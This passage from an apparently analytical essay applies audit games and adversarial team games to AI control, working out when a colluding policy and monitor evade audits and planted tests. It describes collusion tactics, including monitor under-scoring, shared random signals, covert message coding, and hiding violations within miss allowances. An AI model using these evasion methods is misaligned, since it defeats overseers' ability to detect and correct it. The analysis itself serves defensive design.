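With 200 audits, honest reporting is an equilibrium, because a single liar would be one of about 500 claiming thorough testing and would face a 40% chance of an audit. But if all 500 who could lie do so, there are 1,000 claimants and the chance falls to 20%, which is too low to deter them, so lying is also an equilibrium. No audit rule can prevent this second equilibrium, because the chance is only 20% even if every audit goes to a claim of thorough testing. Leaving aside the cost of audits, the designer gets 2,000 in the honest equilibrium and 400 in the dishonest one.

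The general limit is nβ, where n is the number of agents and β is the difference between the two highest payments divided by the penalty for falsely claiming the highest type. Here β is 1/4, so the limit is 250 audits. If the budget is at or below the limit, everyone claiming the highest type is an equilibrium under any rule. If the budget is above it, the designer can guarantee itself the payoff of its best equilibrium. In the example, the designer announces that it will audit a quarter of the claims of thorough testing if there are 500 of them, and will spend its whole budget on them if there are more. The agents then report honestly, and the designer carries out only 125 audits. It still needs a budget of more than 250 audits, because the rule works only if the designer could audit more than a quarter of all 1,000 agents.

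With a budget of 200, lying becomes profitable once more than 300 of the 500 agents lie. Separate agents that cannot communicate might never reach that threshold, since the first few liars would expect to lose. Copies of one AI model could reach it more easily, because each has reason to expect the others to make the same choice. A single policy that controlled all 1,000 reports would choose to lie. The pessimistic assumption about equilibria is therefore sensible for AI agents, even though the game-theoretic model does not allow them to make agreements.

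If the budget is too small to deter lying, the designer can still minimise the largest gain from lying. To do this, the designer assigns audits to the most tempting false claim until it is only as tempting as the next, then divides further audits between the two, and so on.

These results assume that audits are always accurate and that there are so many agents that no single report affects the audit rates. Das and colleagues leave smaller groups and unreliable audits to future work. The budget rule also requires the designer to know how many agents really did thorough testing, because otherwise the designer can't tell when too many agents claim to have done it. An agent's type is fixed before the game begins, so the model covers lies about work but not a policy's decision to do the work badly.

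### Choosing the punishment as well as the audits

The models so far either fix the penalty or let the designer raise it with no downside. In *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013), the designer chooses the penalty together with the audit rates, and a harsher penalty lowers the designer's payoff. The main example is a hospital that audits employees' access to patient records. High fines may deter snooping, but they also create a fearful workplace and reduce productivity, even if the hospital never punishes anyone. A comparable drawback for an AI developer might be having to keep a replacement system ready so that it can suspend the one it uses.

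In a simplified example of this trade-off, there are again 1,000 tasks, g is 1, each audit costs 1, and each unit of f costs the designer 10. Deterring every violation then costs 1,000/(1 + f) for audits and 10f for severity. The total is 240 both at f = 4 (200 + 40) and at f = 19 (50 + 190). It is lowest at f = 9, where 100 audits bring it to 190 (100 + 90).

The full model is harder to solve because the targets differ. The adversary attacks one of n targets, and the designer can audit only one, choosing it at random with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The designer also picks a punishment x between 0 and 1, which lowers the designer's payoff by a × x. For any fixed punishment, the designer can find the best probabilities with linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. The designer solves one problem for each target the adversary might attack and keeps the best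 answer. When x can vary, the designer cannot find its best value by repeatedly narrowing a range, because the payoff may rise and fall several times as x increases.

Blocki and colleagues get around this by showing that, apart from some special cases they handle separately, the best solution gives every target except the attacked one either no audits or just enough to make it as attractive as the attacked one. Their algorithm uses this pattern to approximate the best solution to any chosen accuracy in a reasonable time. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), a follow-up, adds several auditors who can each check only certain targets, and punishments that vary by target. The first extension would suit a developer whose security reviewers cannot judge its machine-learning code.

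### Deterrence and detection

Blocki and colleagues note that their model can be used to detect violations or to prevent them. In the basic version, the adversary always attacks something. They add a dummy target where all payoffs are zero so that the adversary can choose not to attack.

The difference can change the effect of a punishment. Suppose a policy can plant a flaw in program A or program B, and the designer can audit only one of them. An undetected flaw is worth 1 to the policy in A and 0.5 in B, where the values are again illustrative. A detected flaw is worth 0 minus the punishment. Both flaws harm the designer equally.

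With no punishment, the designer does best to audit A two-thirds of the time. Auditing A more often would make the policy switch to B, where audits would be rarer. If the policy always plants a flaw, the designer catches it 67% of the time. Raising the punishment to about 0.71 lowers the expected payoff from a flaw in A more than in B, because the designer audits A more often. The designer then has to move some audits to B to keep the policy from switching, and the chance of catching a policy that always plants a flaw falls to about 59%. But at this punishment, a flaw in either program is worth nothing to the policy on average, so a policy that can refrain has no reason to plant one.

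In the more extreme case of a policy that is indifferent to punishment, f is 0 and the designer must audit every task under the deterrence formula. A very large gain has almost the same effect. If g is 1,000 and f is 9, the required audit rate is 99%. An AI system might also have little to lose from getting caught if it expected its developer to replace it soon anyway.

Against a policy that does not fear punishment, audits help only if they find the violation before it causes harm. If a violation would cause harm H, the designer audits at rate p, and an audit comes in time with probability t, the expected harm is H × (1 − p × t). For software, t is close to 1 if the designer audits the code before it is used, and may be close to 0 if the audit comes a month later. An audit that comes too late can still deter a policy that does fear punishment.

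Detection has no threshold like the one for deterrence, so even a few audits have some value. The designer should put them where undetected violations would do the most harm. For example, suppose a violation would cause harm of 100 on any of 100 critical tasks and 20 on any of 900 routine ones, and the policy will commit one violation wherever it expects to do the most damage. Spreading 50 timely audits evenly across all the tasks leaves an expected harm of 95. Using all 50 on the critical tasks reduces it to 50. Checking routine tasks makes sense only with more than 80 audits, because at 80 the expected harm on a critical task has also fallen to 20.

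If the policy commits violations repeatedly, the designer can also limit the damage by shutting it down the first time it gets caught. At an audit rate of 5% and with immediate audits, a policy that violates on every task gets away with about 19 violations on average before the first detection. Shutting it down then is useful if each violation does only a little harm, but not if a single one would be disastrous, since the first violation succeeds 95% of the time.

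The choice is harder when a designer does not know whether the threat of punishment deters its policy. Announcing that it will audit only tasks 1 to 500 protects those tasks if the policy can be deterred, but it also reveals to any policy where violations are safe. The designer could hold back 5 of its 50 audits for the remaining tasks, but it would then protect only 450 tasks instead of 500, and the chance of catching a violation on any one of the other 550 would still be less than 1%.

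## When one adversary controls both the policy and the monitor

The designer's assumptions about collusion determine how far it can rely on the monitor's scores when allocating audits. The most cautious assumption is that a single red team controls both the policy and the monitor.

### The joint game

Take the batch of 1,000 tasks again, with 20 audits, exactly one violation and the same zero-sum payoffs as before. The designer announces a rule that turns the monitor's scores into a selection of 20 tasks, possibly with some random draws. The red team knows the rule but not how the draws will come out. It decides which task will contain the violation and what score the monitor will give each task. The designer looks for the rule with the highest maximin value:

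maximin value = max over rules [ min over the red team's choices (probability of detection) ]

The value is still 2%, as it was without a monitor. The designer can guarantee 2% by ignoring the scores and auditing 20 of the 1,000 tasks at random. It cannot guarantee more, because the red team can put the violation in a random task and have the monitor give random scores. The scores then contain no information about the violation, so any audit rule that selects 20 tasks catches it with probability 20/1,000. With B audits and N tasks, the value is B/N.

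### Flagged audits and random audits

Against a rule that relies on the scores, the red team can do better than random scores. As an illustration, suppose the designer spends a share s of its B audits on the tasks with the highest scores (the flagged tasks) and draws the rest at random from the other tasks. A colluding monitor flags only honest work. The violation is then somewhere among the N − sB unflagged tasks, and the designer audits (1 − s)B of these, so

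probability of detection under collusion = (1 − s)B / (N − sB)

Each audit the designer moves to a flagged task leaves one fewer random audit and one fewer task in the random pool. The lost audit matters more because there are far fewer audits than tasks. The probability therefore falls steadily from B/N at s = 0 to zero at s = 1, so a designer who plans only for the worst case should ignore the monitor.

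If the monitor is honest, let q be the chance that the violation is among the flagged tasks. The designer then detects it with probability

q + (1 − q) × (1 − s)B / (N − sB)

In the earlier example, an honest monitor placed the violation among its 20 highest scores 80% of the time. Suppose it also places the violation among its ten highest scores 60% of the time. The table compares three ways to allocate the 20 audits.

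| Audit rule | Detection if the monitor is honest | Detection if the monitor colludes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 random | 2% | 2% |
| 10 flagged, 10 random | 60% | 1% |
| 20 flagged | 80% | 0% |

Compared with fully random audits, the even split gains 58 percentage points if the monitor is honest and loses one point if it colludes. The loss is small because fully random audits guarantee only a low rate. A designer who keeps half of the audits random keeps at least half of that rate, whatever the monitor does.

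Auditing only unflagged tasks would not stop a colluding monitor from steering audits away from the violation. The red team knows the rule, so it would have the monitor flag the violation, and the designer would never find it.

### Adding a probability of collusion

The worst case treats collusion as certain. Suppose instead that, when a batch contains a violation, the designer puts the chance that the monitor is colluding at c. The overall probability of detection is then

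(1 − c) × detection if honest + c × detection if colluding

Of the three rules in the table, auditing only flagged tasks is best if c is below about 95%. The even split is best between about 95% and 98%, and fully random audits are best above that.

These thresholds are high because a random audit adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of detection. With an honest monitor, auditing one of the ten highest scores adds 6 points on average, and auditing one of the next ten adds 2. Even if the monitor has only a 5% chance of being honest, auditing one of the next ten adds about as much as a random audit.

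However, c is the chance of collusion given a violation, which can be much higher than the overall chance of collusion. Suppose the policy always commits a violation when the monitor is colluding, but does so in only 1% of batches when the monitor is honest. If the monitor colludes in 200 of 1,000 batches, there are 200 violations under collusion and only 8 under honest monitoring. The overall chance of collusion is 20%, but c is 96%, which is high enough to favour the even split. If the designer responded by ignoring the flags, an honest monitor would deter the policy less, and the policy might commit violations more often.

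The calculation resembles a hidden-role game, such as the party game Mafia, in which chance assigns players to two teams and only one team knows who is on which side. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a general theory of such games and lists AI alignment among the applications. Here, the policy is always on the hostile team and chance decides whether the monitor joins it. A colluding monitor has to give scores that an honest one might have given, since any other score would reveal its side. This is easy when most batches are honest, because the items an honest monitor flags usually turn out to be clean as well.

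Carminati and colleagues also measure what the uninformed team loses by not knowing the assignment. Depending on the game, knowing it can multiply the team's payoff by up to 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely assignment. If the monitor is equally likely to be honest or colluding, the limit is a factor of 2. The benefit is much smaller in the audit example. A designer who knew whether the monitor was honest would audit flagged tasks if it was and random tasks if it was not, and would detect 41% of violations instead of 40%. Exposing a colluding monitor is therefore useful mainly because the designer can replace it.

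### Repeated violations

A policy that commits violations repeatedly gives random audits more chances to find one. If audits detect each violation with probability d, they find at least one of k violations with probability 1 − (1 − d)^k. The table gives this probability for 50 batches with one violation each.

| Audit rule | Honest monitor | Colluding monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 random | 64% | 64% |
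| 10 flagged, 10 random | Nearly 100% | 40% |
| 20 flagged | Nearly 100% | 0% |

The even split is now better than auditing only flagged tasks for almost any chance of collusion, because both almost always succeed when the monitor is honest. Fully random audits are best once c exceeds about 60%, compared with 98% for a single violation. A designer who expects a long series of violations should therefore rely less on the flags than one who expects a single violation.

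The figures for the honest monitor assume that its mistakes are independent from batch to batch. If the policy finds a kind of violation that the monitor always misses, the policy can keep committing it, and the designer does no better than with a colluding monitor.

Under collusion, the average number of violations before the first detection is 49 with random audits and 98 with the even split. The even split therefore roughly doubles the damage from a long series of small violations.

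Random audits also provide evidence about the monitor. Under the even split, a random audit is 2.5 times as likely to find an unflagged violation if the monitor is colluding, because an honest monitor would have flagged 60% of violations. If the designer put the chance of collusion at 10% for a batch with a violation, one such find would raise it to 22%, and a second to 41%. Such finds are rare, which is one reason to plant violations.

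### What colluders lose when they cannot coordinate

The joint game treats the policy and the monitor as a single player, though they may be separate systems that cannot communicate. Research on *adversarial team games* studies how much this difference matters. In these games, several players with identical payoffs face an opponent with the opposite payoff. Most papers on these games call the opponent the adversary, but here the opponent is the designer, and the policy and monitor are the team.

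von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, analysed teams whose members can agree on probabilities in advance but must then draw their actions independently. A team-maxmin equilibrium gives such a team the best payoff it can guarantee. According to Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, von Stengel and Koller showed that, against a single opponent, these equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria that are best for the team.

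A small example shows what the team loses. The policy writes two programs, A and B, and hides a flaw in one of them that the monitor cannot find without knowing where to look. The monitor has to approve one program and reject the other, and the designer can audit only one. The flaw gets through if it is in the program that the monitor approves and the designer does not audit. This example is invented, but the game is equivalent to one with three matching pennies in Farina (2021), *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, a set of lecture notes. In the table, 1 means that the flaw gets through.

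| | Designer audits A | Designer audits B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in A, monitor approves A | 0 | 1 |
| Flaw in B, monitor approves B | 1 | 0 |
| Flaw in one program, monitor approves the other | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the policy puts the flaw in A with probability x, and the monitor independently approves A with probability y. The flaw gets through with probability xy if the designer audits B, and (1 − x)(1 − y) if it audits A. A designer who knows x and y chooses the audit that gives the smaller probability. If x + y is at most 1, the smaller probability is xy, and the monitor can raise it to x(1 − x) by setting y = 1 − x, which has a maximum of 1/4 at x = 1/2. Swapping A and B gives the same limit when x + y is above 1, so the highest success rate the colluders can guarantee is 1/4.

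They do badly because they choose different programs half the time. If they both saw a coin flip that the designer couldn't see, they could choose A together on heads and B together on tails. The designer would then audit the wrong program half the time, which would double their success rate to 1/2. *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023) notes that team members who can correlate their choices in this way can be treated as one player.

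The shared signal can come from a common clock instead of a conversation. Farina points out that team members can use the clock to pick the same plan at random, as long as they have agreed on the plans. Two AI systems with similar training might not even need that agreement, although no theorem here proves this.

Even if the designer reads every message, the policy and the monitor may still be able to coordinate. Carminati and colleagues describe a game in which one team member learns a secret bit and sends a one-bit message that everyone sees. The team wins if the second member guesses the bit correctly and the opponent guesses wrongly. If the team members share a coin flip hidden from the opponent, the first can send the true bit on heads and the opposite bit on tails. The second member can then always decode the message, while the opponent learns nothing from it. The team wins half the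 time with this strategy, compared with a quarter of the time without the coin.

Colluders gain even more if one of them can learn the designer's choice. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) considers a "spy", a team member who takes no action but can observe the opponent's move and report it to the others. In one of the paper's games, the team has to match the opponent's choice among m options. A spy raises the team's success rate from 1/m to 1 when only one other member has to choose. In the example with two programs, a monitor that learned which program the designer would audit and told the policy in time would raise the colluders' success rate from 1/2 to 1.

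### Announcing the audit rule to colluders

The 1/4 in the example assumes that the designer can respond to the colluders' probabilities. Farina shows that the result changes if the opponent, here the designer, commits first. Suppose the designer announces that it will audit each program half the time. The policy and monitor can then both choose A, and the flaw gets through half the time. They no longer need to randomise, so they lose nothing by lacking a shared coin. They still have to settle on the same program, but they may manage this by picking an obvious one, such as the first on the list.

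Commitment therefore has a drawback that was absent when the designer faced only the policy. It can deter a policy that fears punishment, but it also removes the disadvantage that colluders have when they lack a shared signal. If they have one, commitment does not hurt the designer, because they succeed half the time whether or not the designer commits.

A designer could try to preserve the handicap by keeping its rule secret, but this works only until the colluders infer the rule or find a shared signal. The designer may not notice when either happens.

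### How large the handicap is

*Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) defines the "price of uncorrelation" as the team's payoff with correlated choices divided by its payoff without them. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, n players in total and m options for each, the price is at most m^(n−2). For two colluders and a designer, that limit is m. The example with two programs reaches the limit, since 1/2 is twice 1/4. If there were 1,000 options and all three players had to match, the team would succeed once in 1,000 attempts with a shared signal and once in a million without one.

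The average loss can be much smaller than this limit. When Basilico and colleagues generated games with random payoffs, the ratio for three players approached about 1.15 as the number of options grew. Celli and Gatti found that teams in random sequential games lost very little from being unable to communicate, although the loss can in theory be arbitrarily large. These averages do not show how much real colluders would lose, because a game designed to catch violations is not random.

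How much the policy and the monitor have to coordinate depends on whether the monitor can recognise the violation. In the example with two programs, the monitor could not find the flaw, so it had to guess what the policy had done. In the batch of 1,000 tasks, the monitor reads all the work. If it is skilled enough to catch the violation as an honest monitor, it can instead give the violation a low score, and the two systems need neither a message nor a shared coin.

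Suppose a colluding monitor recognises the violation 80% of the time and otherwise flags tasks at random. Under the even split, the chance of detection is 1% when the monitor recognises the violation and 2% when it does not. Overall, the chance is about 1.2%, so the lack of communication hardly helps the designer.

This also limits what the designer can learn by cutting off communication between the systems. Idowu and colleagues suggest that audits could check whether coordination persists when the designer disturbs or partly removes communication. If it stops, the designer has found a channel the systems used to coordinate. If it continues, the systems may be colluding through what they both observe, or they may be making the same mistakes.

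### The assumptions behind the worst case

The joint game makes four assumptions about the adversary:

- It knows the designer's rule, though not the outcome of random draws.
- It coordinates the policy and the monitor perfectly.
- It does not have to pay the monitor to stay silent.
- It does not fear punishment.

In their work on hidden-role games, Carminati and colleagues defend the first assumption. If the hostile team had to commit to its strategy first, the honest players could agree on a passphrase unknown to their enemies and identify one another immediately, which would remove the problem of hidden enemies from the model without solving it. An AI developer has a more practical reason to make the same assumption. A policy that has trained under an audit rule, or worked under it for thousands of batches, may have adapted to the rule even if nobody described it to the policy.

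Whether to model hostile players as one player or several depends on the setting. *Hidden-Role Games* treats them as separate in most tabletop games, because they are different people, but as a single player when one attacker controls several computers in a network. A policy and a monitor that are copies of one model fall somewhere between these cases. The choice sometimes makes no difference. Carminati and colleagues found that the hostile team in the five- and six-player versions of the board game Avalon would gain nothing from perfect coordination.

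Perfect coordination also makes the game easier to solve. If the number of players is fixed, private communication is available and the hostile players are a minority, an algorithm can find the game's value in time polynomial in the size of the game. If the hostile players are uncoordinated, the problem is coNP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist for all cases. Designers who model the colluders as separate players may therefore have a more realistic game that they cannot solve.

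The last two assumptions describe the strongest form of shared-goal collusion. A designer who makes them does not need to estimate either system's goals, which may be very hard to measure.

The assumption about punishment can make random audits look less useful than they are, since 20 audits with only a 2% chance of finding a violation may still deter it. Idowu and colleagues argue that random audits make stable collusion harder by leaving the colluders uncertain. This is plausible when each colluder worries about being caught, but uncertainty would not affect colluders who fear nothing and have no agreement to maintain.

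### Does the worst case make every monitor worthless?

The main objection to using the worst case as the criterion is that it gives the designer no reason to have a monitor. The value B/N does not depend on how accurate the monitor is when honest, so a monitor that finds 80% of violations is worth the same as one that finds 5% or one that gives random scores. The criterion cannot help a developer choose between monitors or decide whether to improve one. In the audit example, a designer who followed it would give up 58 percentage points of detection to protect one percentage point.

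This objection is a convincing argument against using the maximin value to divide up the audits, but a weaker one against calculating it. A developer that wants a 90% chance of catching a single violation, even if the monitor colludes, has to audit 900 of the 1,000 tasks. If it can audit only 20, it can't reach 90% however it splits them between flagged and random tasks. It then has to find independent evidence that the monitor is honest, limit what the policy can do, or accept the risk.

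The designer can also set a minimum detection rate under collusion and choose the best rule that meets it. For example, under the formula, a minimum of 1.5% allows 5 flagged audits and 15 random ones. If an honest monitor places the violation among its five highest scores 40% of the time, this rule detects 41% of violations when the monitor is honest. Compared with 20 random audits, the rule lowers the guaranteed detection rate by half a percentage point and raises the rate with an honest monitor by 39 points. Choosing the minimum still requires judgement, but it does not require a precise probability of collusion.

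Other models make the adversary less extreme. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* distinguishes three cases: a pure worst case, agents that respond to monitoring while pursuing their own task, and agents that try to harm the operator as much as possible. It also adds the expected loss from false alarms to that from missed collusion, whereas the audit game counts only detection. The self-interested agents in Das and colleagues' model are another intermediate case. Both approaches can give better results than the joint game, but only if the designer is right about what the agents want.

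### Assumptions that favour the designer

The joint game is still optimistic in some respects, such as its assumption that an audit always recognises a violation. If audits recognise only 70% of violations, the guaranteed detection rate falls from 2% to 1.4%. A red team could lower it further by choosing violations that auditors find difficult to recognise. If auditors recognise 90% of ordinary flaws but only 10% of subtle ones, the red team will choose a subtle one, and the guaranteed rate falls to 0.2%.

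False alarms cause a different problem. Suppose audits wrongly flag 5% of honest work. Twenty random audits per batch then produce about one false alarm, but find the real violation in only one batch out of 50, so about 98% of flagged work is honest. A designer who punished the policy or replaced the monitor after every alarm would nearly always be reacting to a mistake.

The game also assumes that the random draw stays secret until the policy has finished its work. If the draw leaks, the guarantee falls to zero. The designer can reduce this risk by making the draw only after the batch is complete, on a system that neither the policy nor the monitor can access.

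Finally, the monitor in this game can only assign scores. It cannot change the work, alter the audit results or influence the auditors. Preventing influence on the auditors may be hard if they see the scores, because a low score could make them check less carefully. Suppose a low score from a colluding monitor reduces an auditor's chance of recognising the violation from 100% to 50%. Fully random audits would then detect it 1% of the time instead of 2%, even though the designer ignored the scores when choosing what to audit. Hiding the scores from the auditors would restore the 2% detection rate.

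## Testing the monitor with planted violations

Random audits seldom expose a colluding monitor. A planted violation is more likely to expose one because the designer already knows where the violation is and can tell immediately from the monitor's report, without an audit, whether the monitor caught it.

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) turns this idea into a contract for a monitor whose work takes effort and whose observations nobody else can see. An earlier working-paper version (Rahman, 2010) introduces the contract with a story about a restaurant.

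### The owner and the till

Ann owns the restaurant. She hires Bob to compare the money in the till with the bills every night, and she is too busy to check his work. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one every night without counting. A bonus for reporting no mismatch has the same problem. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie or to count.

Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till herself on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will get him paid.

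Rahman lists many real versions of this arrangement. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on airport inspectors' screens. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, gives workers some images whose quality is already known. Police investigators have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in.

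If a waiter steals on a night when Ann takes nothing, her rule costs Bob his wage for reporting the mismatch. He still reports it because he assumes that Ann took the money, but if he could recognise the waiter's theft, he would earn more by hiding it. In Rahman's equilibrium, everyone follows instructions, so no waiter steals. A designer who expects real violations can fix the problem by auditing any task where the monitor reports a violation that the designer didn't plant, and paying the monitor if the violation is real.

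### Robinson and Friday

Rahman gives the exact contract for a worker, Friday, and his monitor, Robinson. Friday corresponds to the policy and Robinson to the AI monitor. Effort lowers each one's payoff by 1. The table shows their payoffs before any payments, with Robinson's first.

| | Friday works | Friday shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Robinson monitors | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Robinson rests | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

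If Robinson monitors, he learns for certain whether Friday worked. If he rests, he learns nothing.

The owner would like Friday to work almost all the time and Robinson to monitor only occasionally. But if Friday always worked, Robinson would know the correct report in advance and would never monitor, and Friday would then shirk. The owner therefore randomly asks Friday either to work, with probability μ, or to shirk, with probability 1 − μ; the request to shirk is the planted test. The owner independently asks Robinson to monitor with probability σ, and neither man learns the other's instruction.

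If the owner asked Robinson to rest, it pays nothing. If it asked him to monitor, it makes the following payments, again with Robinson's listed first.

| | Owner asked Friday to work | Owner asked Friday to shirk |
|---|---|---|
| Robinson reports that Friday worked | 1/μ, 1/σ | 0, 0 |
| Robinson reports that Friday shirked | 0, 0 | 1/(1 − μ), 0 |

Suppose the owner asks Robinson to monitor. His expected payoffs are

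- μ × 1/μ + (1 − μ) × 1/(1 − μ) = 2 if he monitors and tells the truth
- 1 + μ × 1/μ = 2 if he rests and reports that Friday worked
- 1 + (1 − μ) × 1/(1 − μ) = 2 if he rests and reports that Friday shirked

Robinson gets the same payoff from monitoring as from either guess, so he has no reason to disobey. If the owner paid him 10% more, monitoring would bring him 2.2 and either guess would bring him 2.1, so he would strictly prefer to monitor.

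Friday faces a similar choice. If he works when the owner asks him to, he earns 1/σ with probability σ, which averages 1. Shirking would save him effort worth 1 but earn him nothing.

### The cost of rare tests

In each test, the owner loses whatever Friday would have produced. Rahman suggests that the owner could avoid this loss by asking Friday to do something harmless instead, such as changing the colour of his socks. An AI developer could plant an odd but harmless comment in a program. That would show whether the monitor had read the program, but not whether it could find a security flaw. A monitor might learn to look only for odd comments. A more realistic test would contain an actual flaw, which the developer would have to write and later remove.

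Rarer tests are cheaper in this respect, but they require larger payments. Suppose the owner asks Friday to shirk on 1% of tasks. If Robinson rests and always reports that Friday worked, he is right 99% of the time and loses money only on the tests. The payment for catching a test, Y, has to make up for the effort of monitoring ordinary tasks too:

(1 − μ) × Y ≥ 1, so Y ≥ 1/(1 − μ) = 100

The payment for correctly reporting honest work is only about 1.01. Robinson's average pay stays at 2 per monitored task as the tests become rarer, but more of it depends on a few large payments.

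Rahman notes that real payments may have an upper limit. If the owner could pay at most 20 for a report and could not impose fines, it would have to test Robinson on at least 5% of tasks. The payments can also stand for the value of a continuing relationship. A patient monitor that would lose its job for missing a planted violation may not need a large bonus for reporting one.

Rahman extends the result to any finite number of people and actions. Whatever those people prefer, the owner can get as close as it likes to a desired pattern of behaviour if every departure from that pattern would change the reports under some behaviour that the owner can occasionally request. Nobody has to check for shortcuts by the monitor that never change the reports, since a monitor that takes them exposes the workers just as well. However, the theorem considers only one person's departure at a time, with everyone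 else honest and obedient, so it does not cover two people who depart from the plan together.

### When the worker tells the monitor

Rahman acknowledges that the contract fails if Friday tells Robinson what the owner asked him to do. Robinson can then rest and still give the report that earns his payment, so his payoff rises from 2 to 3. When the owner asks Friday to work, Friday can shirk and still receive his payment because Robinson will report that he worked, so Friday's payoff rises from 1 to 2. The owner pays both men in full though neither makes any effort, and neither has to bribe the other.

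Rahman replies that silence is still an equilibrium. Friday's message is cheap talk, meaning that sending it has no direct effect on payoffs and proves nothing. Friday gains nothing by sending honest messages if Robinson ignores them, and Robinson is right to ignore them if they carry no information. Rahman adds that collusion depends on whether the agents can communicate, so it need not always be a problem.

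This reply shows that collusion is not inevitable, but it gives the designer little assurance, because there is also an equilibrium in which Friday tells the truth, Robinson believes him, and both are better off. A designer who plans for the worst equilibrium, as Das and colleagues do, has to expect this truthful one, especially if the policy and monitor are copies of the same model.

Rahman describes a modified contract that also pays Friday when the owner asked him to shirk and Robinson wrongly reports that he worked. This gives Friday a reason to claim that every task is an ordinary one, so Robinson cannot rely on what he says. But the contract can't stop Robinson from buying the information. It would also do little against shared-goal collusion, because a policy whose main goal is the success of a later violation will give up a small payment to help the monitor pass its tests.

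An AI developer can also keep the tests secret from the policy by inserting flaws into some of the results after the policy has finished a batch. The policy does not know where these tests are, but it knows which violation is its own. If the policy and monitor share a signal of the kind discussed earlier, the policy can use it to mark that violation, and the monitor can safely report all the others. Without such a mark, the monitor has to recognise the policy's violation for itself.

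### If the monitor cannot recognise the tests

The calculations in this part and the next two are illustrations and do not come from a published model. Suppose a batch contains one real violation and t planted tests, and a colluding monitor notices all of them. The designer checks the test results before using any of the work and discards the batch if the monitor failed to report a test. If the monitor reports the real violation, an audit confirms it. The colluders therefore succeed only if the monitor reports every test and hides the real violation.

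A monitor that cannot tell them apart might report each one with probability r. Its chance of success is then

r^t × (1 − r)

A higher r makes the monitor more likely to pass the tests but less likely to hide the real violation. Its success rate is highest when r = t/(t + 1), where it is about 1/(e(t + 1)). The exact rate is 25% for one test, 3.9% for nine and 0.4% for 99.

If the monitor sees the whole batch before reporting anything, it can do better by picking one of the t + 1 violations at random, hiding it and reporting the rest. This hides the real violation with probability 1/(t + 1), which is 50% with one planted violation and 1% with 99. Hiding exactly one violation would be harder for separate copies of the monitor that each read one task and share no memory.

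Testing the monitor with planted violations is far more effective than random audits. A hidden violation gets through 98% of the time when 20 of 1,000 tasks are audited at random, but at most 1% of the time when the monitor faces 99 tests that it cannot recognise as tests.

### If the monitor usually recognises them

Now suppose the monitor can often tell a real violation from a planted one. It recognises the real violation, and hides it, with probability 1 − a. It mistakes any given test for the real violation, and hides that test, with probability b. The colluders succeed with probability

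(1 − a) × (1 − b)^t

With a = 10%, b = 1% and t = 100, this is 0.9 × 0.366, or 33%. The table shows how it changes with b and the number of tests when a stays at 10%.

| Chance of mistaking a test for the real violation (b) | 10 tests | 100 tests | 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89% | 81% | 67% |
| 1% | 81% | 33% | 4% |
| 5% | 54% | 0.5% | Almost 0% |

The monitor has only one chance to overlook the real violation, so the error rate a reduces its success rate only slightly. But it has t chances to mistake a test for the real violation, so even a small b can make the plan fail. If b is zero, extra tests have no effect.

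Whether the colluders try depends on what they stand to gain and lose compared with honest work. If success is worth G to them, and any failure exposes them and costs them L, the reasoning behind the deterrence formula for audits implies that collusion pays when their chance of success, S, is high enough:

S > L / (G + L)

At a success rate of 33%, colluding is worthwhile if the gain from success is more than about twice the loss from exposure. In the earliest example, an undetected violation had a payoff of 1 and a detected one had a payoff of −49. Colluders with those payoffs would need a success rate above 98%, so they would not collude at any success rate in the table. If the gain from success was 1,000 and the loss from exposure only 9, they would need just 0.9%. With those payoffs, 99 tests would deter a monitor that cannot recognise them if it had to report on each task separately,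 but not if it could plan across the batch.

Colluders who do not fear exposure will try to collude whatever the odds of being caught. Against them, planted tests, like audits, reduce the harm only if the designer checks the results before using the work.

### Allowing for honest mistakes

So far, a single missed test has been enough to reject the batch, which is too strict if honest monitors also miss some violations. An honest monitor that misses 2% of tests on average has an 87% chance of missing at least one out of 100. To reject such a monitor less than 5% of the time, the designer has to tolerate up to five misses.

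A colluding monitor can use the same allowance. If it sees the whole batch but cannot recognise the tests, it can hide six violations chosen at random. If the real one is among them, it has missed only five tests and passes. In general, if the designer tolerates k misses, the chance of success is

(k + 1) / (t + 1)

With 100 tests, this rises from 1% when the designer tolerates no misses to 6% when it tolerates five.

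A less accurate honest monitor requires a larger allowance. If it misses 20% of tests, the designer has to tolerate 27 misses in 100, and the colluders succeed 28% of the time. With 1,000 tests, the designer can set the limit at about 221 misses, which reduces their success rate to 22%. More tests bring the rate closer to 20% but not below it, because a colluding monitor can always hide violations as often as an honest one misses them. To get below 20%, the designer needs a more accurate monitor, which gives a reason to value accuracy that the worst-case analysis did not.

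The allowance gives much more help to a colluding monitor that recognises the tests. Suppose such a monitor is as skilled as the honest one that misses 2% of tests, and again a = 10% and b = 1%. It misses about 3% of tests, some through lack of skill and some because it mistakes them for the real violation. It stays within the five-miss limit 92% of the time, and its overall chance of success is 83%. If the designer tolerated no misses, this monitor would succeed only 4% of the time, but the designer would also reject most honest monitors.

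The designer could reduce the allowance by planting only violations that an honest monitor almost never misses. However, these easy violations may look different from those a capable policy would commit, which would make it easier for a colluding monitor to recognise them as tests.

### How often AI systems recognise tests

Researchers have not measured a and b directly. The closest evidence concerns *evaluation awareness*, an AI model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use.

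*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts of AI systems at work came from tests. Of the transcripts, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five differently worded questions about each transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated a test. The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

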